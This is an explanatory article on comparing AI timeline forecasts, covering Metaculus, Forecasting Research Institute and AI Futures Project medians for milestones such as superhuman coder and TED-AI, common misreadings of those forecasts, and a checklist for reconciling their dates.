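Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has separate questions about "weakly general AI" and the more demanding "first general AI system". In July 2025 the medians were 2027 and 2033. A year later, they were August 2028 and October 2032 on Metaculus's own list. The easier milestone had moved later and the harder one slightly earlier, so a reader who followed only one question could have misjudged the other.

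The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026 for *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026). The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records.

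Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median probability for that was 80%. Someone who accepted both of the experts' medians would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, so their unconditional median would be later than 2050. The panel was also forecasting when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives.

The median date from the institute's experts is about 17 years later than Lifland's for TED-AI, and the condition makes the real difference larger. Most of this gap probably comes from a disagreement about AI rather than from the institute's demanding definition, which people often use to explain its late dates. Neither milestone is clearly harder than the other. A TED-AI has to match top experts, which is a higher standard than the institute's 90th percentile, but it has to do so at *virtually* all cognitive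 tasks, while the institute's milestone covers every occupation.

### Two common misreadings

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode for superhuman AI, the single year he thought most likely. His median had already moved to 2028, and his co-authors' medians were later still. Many people have misread the title of AI 2027 as the year its authors expected superhuman AI.

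When the new model came out, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his prediction. In its January 2026 clarification, the AI Futures Project objected that some of them had implied he was confident about 2027 and that some had compared his old mode with a new median. Some had also mistaken the dates on the model's website for his, when the site showed Lifland's settings by default. The project admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and it switched the default to Kokotajlo's settings.

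These mistakes can add years to the apparent change in a forecast. Lifland's version of the model put TED-AI at around mid-2036, so a reader who compared that with 2027 would think the forecast had slipped by nine years. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030.

Both the headline milestone and the forecasters' expectations changed between April and December 2025, and the switch from SC to AC hid about a year of the delay in Lifland's forecast. His median was 2030 for SC in April and mid-2032 for AC in December, a difference of about two years. But AC is the easier milestone. With his settings, the new model puts AC in late 2030 and SC in December 2031, about a year later. (The comparison is rough, because the AC date is the median of many simulations and the SC date comes from one run at median settings.) Adding that year to the two-year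 difference gives a delay of about three years for SC.

By April 2026 his median for AC was mid-2030, almost the same as his SC date a year earlier. But he had not returned to his original view. His TED-AI median, which doesn't depend on the switch from SC to AC, was still about two years later than in April 2025.

A one-year gap between AC and SC is surprisingly short, because an SC has to get at least 900 times as much work out of each chip. At most of the recent rates of price decline, a 900-fold gain would take between 21 months and just over four years. The model's gap is probably shorter because AI is already very efficient at most coding tasks by the time it masters the last one, and because AI is speeding up research by then. A forecaster who doubts either explanation should put SC further behind AC.

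Even a series of dates with one label can mix several milestones. The project's graph of Kokotajlo's AGI medians starts with 2070 in 2018, which the project derived from his 30% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The November 2020 figure comes from his 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030, and a 2023 figure refers to automating 99% of fully remote jobs. On the graph, his median falls from 2050 to 2030 within 2020, and some of that fall may be due to the change of milestone, since a point of no return could come before TED-AI.

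### How to compare two forecasts

Most of these problems disappear if a reader checks a few things before comparing dates.

1. Write out what the AI has to do in each forecast. If the milestones differ, look for someone who has dated both and use the gap between their dates as a rough conversion. It's worth trying more than one person's gap, since Kokotajlo's gap between AC and TED-AI is one year and Lifland's is three.
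2. Check whether the AI has to be public. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when the leading company would have an SC internally, and they guessed that public models were 1.2 months behind (80% interval: about a week to 6 months). Outsiders might find out later still. Redwood Research warns that it could take longer to judge Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 if companies don't quickly release their best systems.
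3. Compare the requirements for speed and cost. OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028 has neither, so it could meet that target well before anyone has a SAR.
4. Make sure that both dates are the same statistic. A mode, a median and a single run at median settings can be years apart, and so can a model's output and its author's overall judgement. Some companies' predictions don't come with a clear probability at all. Redwood Research found that some of Anthropic's statements about powerful AI sounded as if the company thought it more likely than not, while others didn't.
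5. Look for conditions. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supply chains. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its supplementary materials implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, although some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there wouldn't be any. Part of the small change between April and August could therefore be a change in what they were forecasting.
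6. Note when each forecast was made. Lifland's median for TED-AI moved seven years earlier between January 2024 and April 2025, then about four years later by January 2026.

Lifland's median for SC was 2030 in April 2025, and Kokotajlo's median for AC was mid-2028 in April 2026. Both are overall judgements about a company's internal systems, and they look about two years apart. Adding the model's one-year gap between AC and SC would put Kokotajlo's SC date at around mid-2029, removing about half of the difference. His own gap may well be shorter than a year, because he expects faster progress than Lifland does, and then more of the difference would remain. The forecasts were also made a year apart, and Lifland's TED-AI median moved about two years later in that time, so using his 2030 date probably understates how much they disagreed by April 2026.
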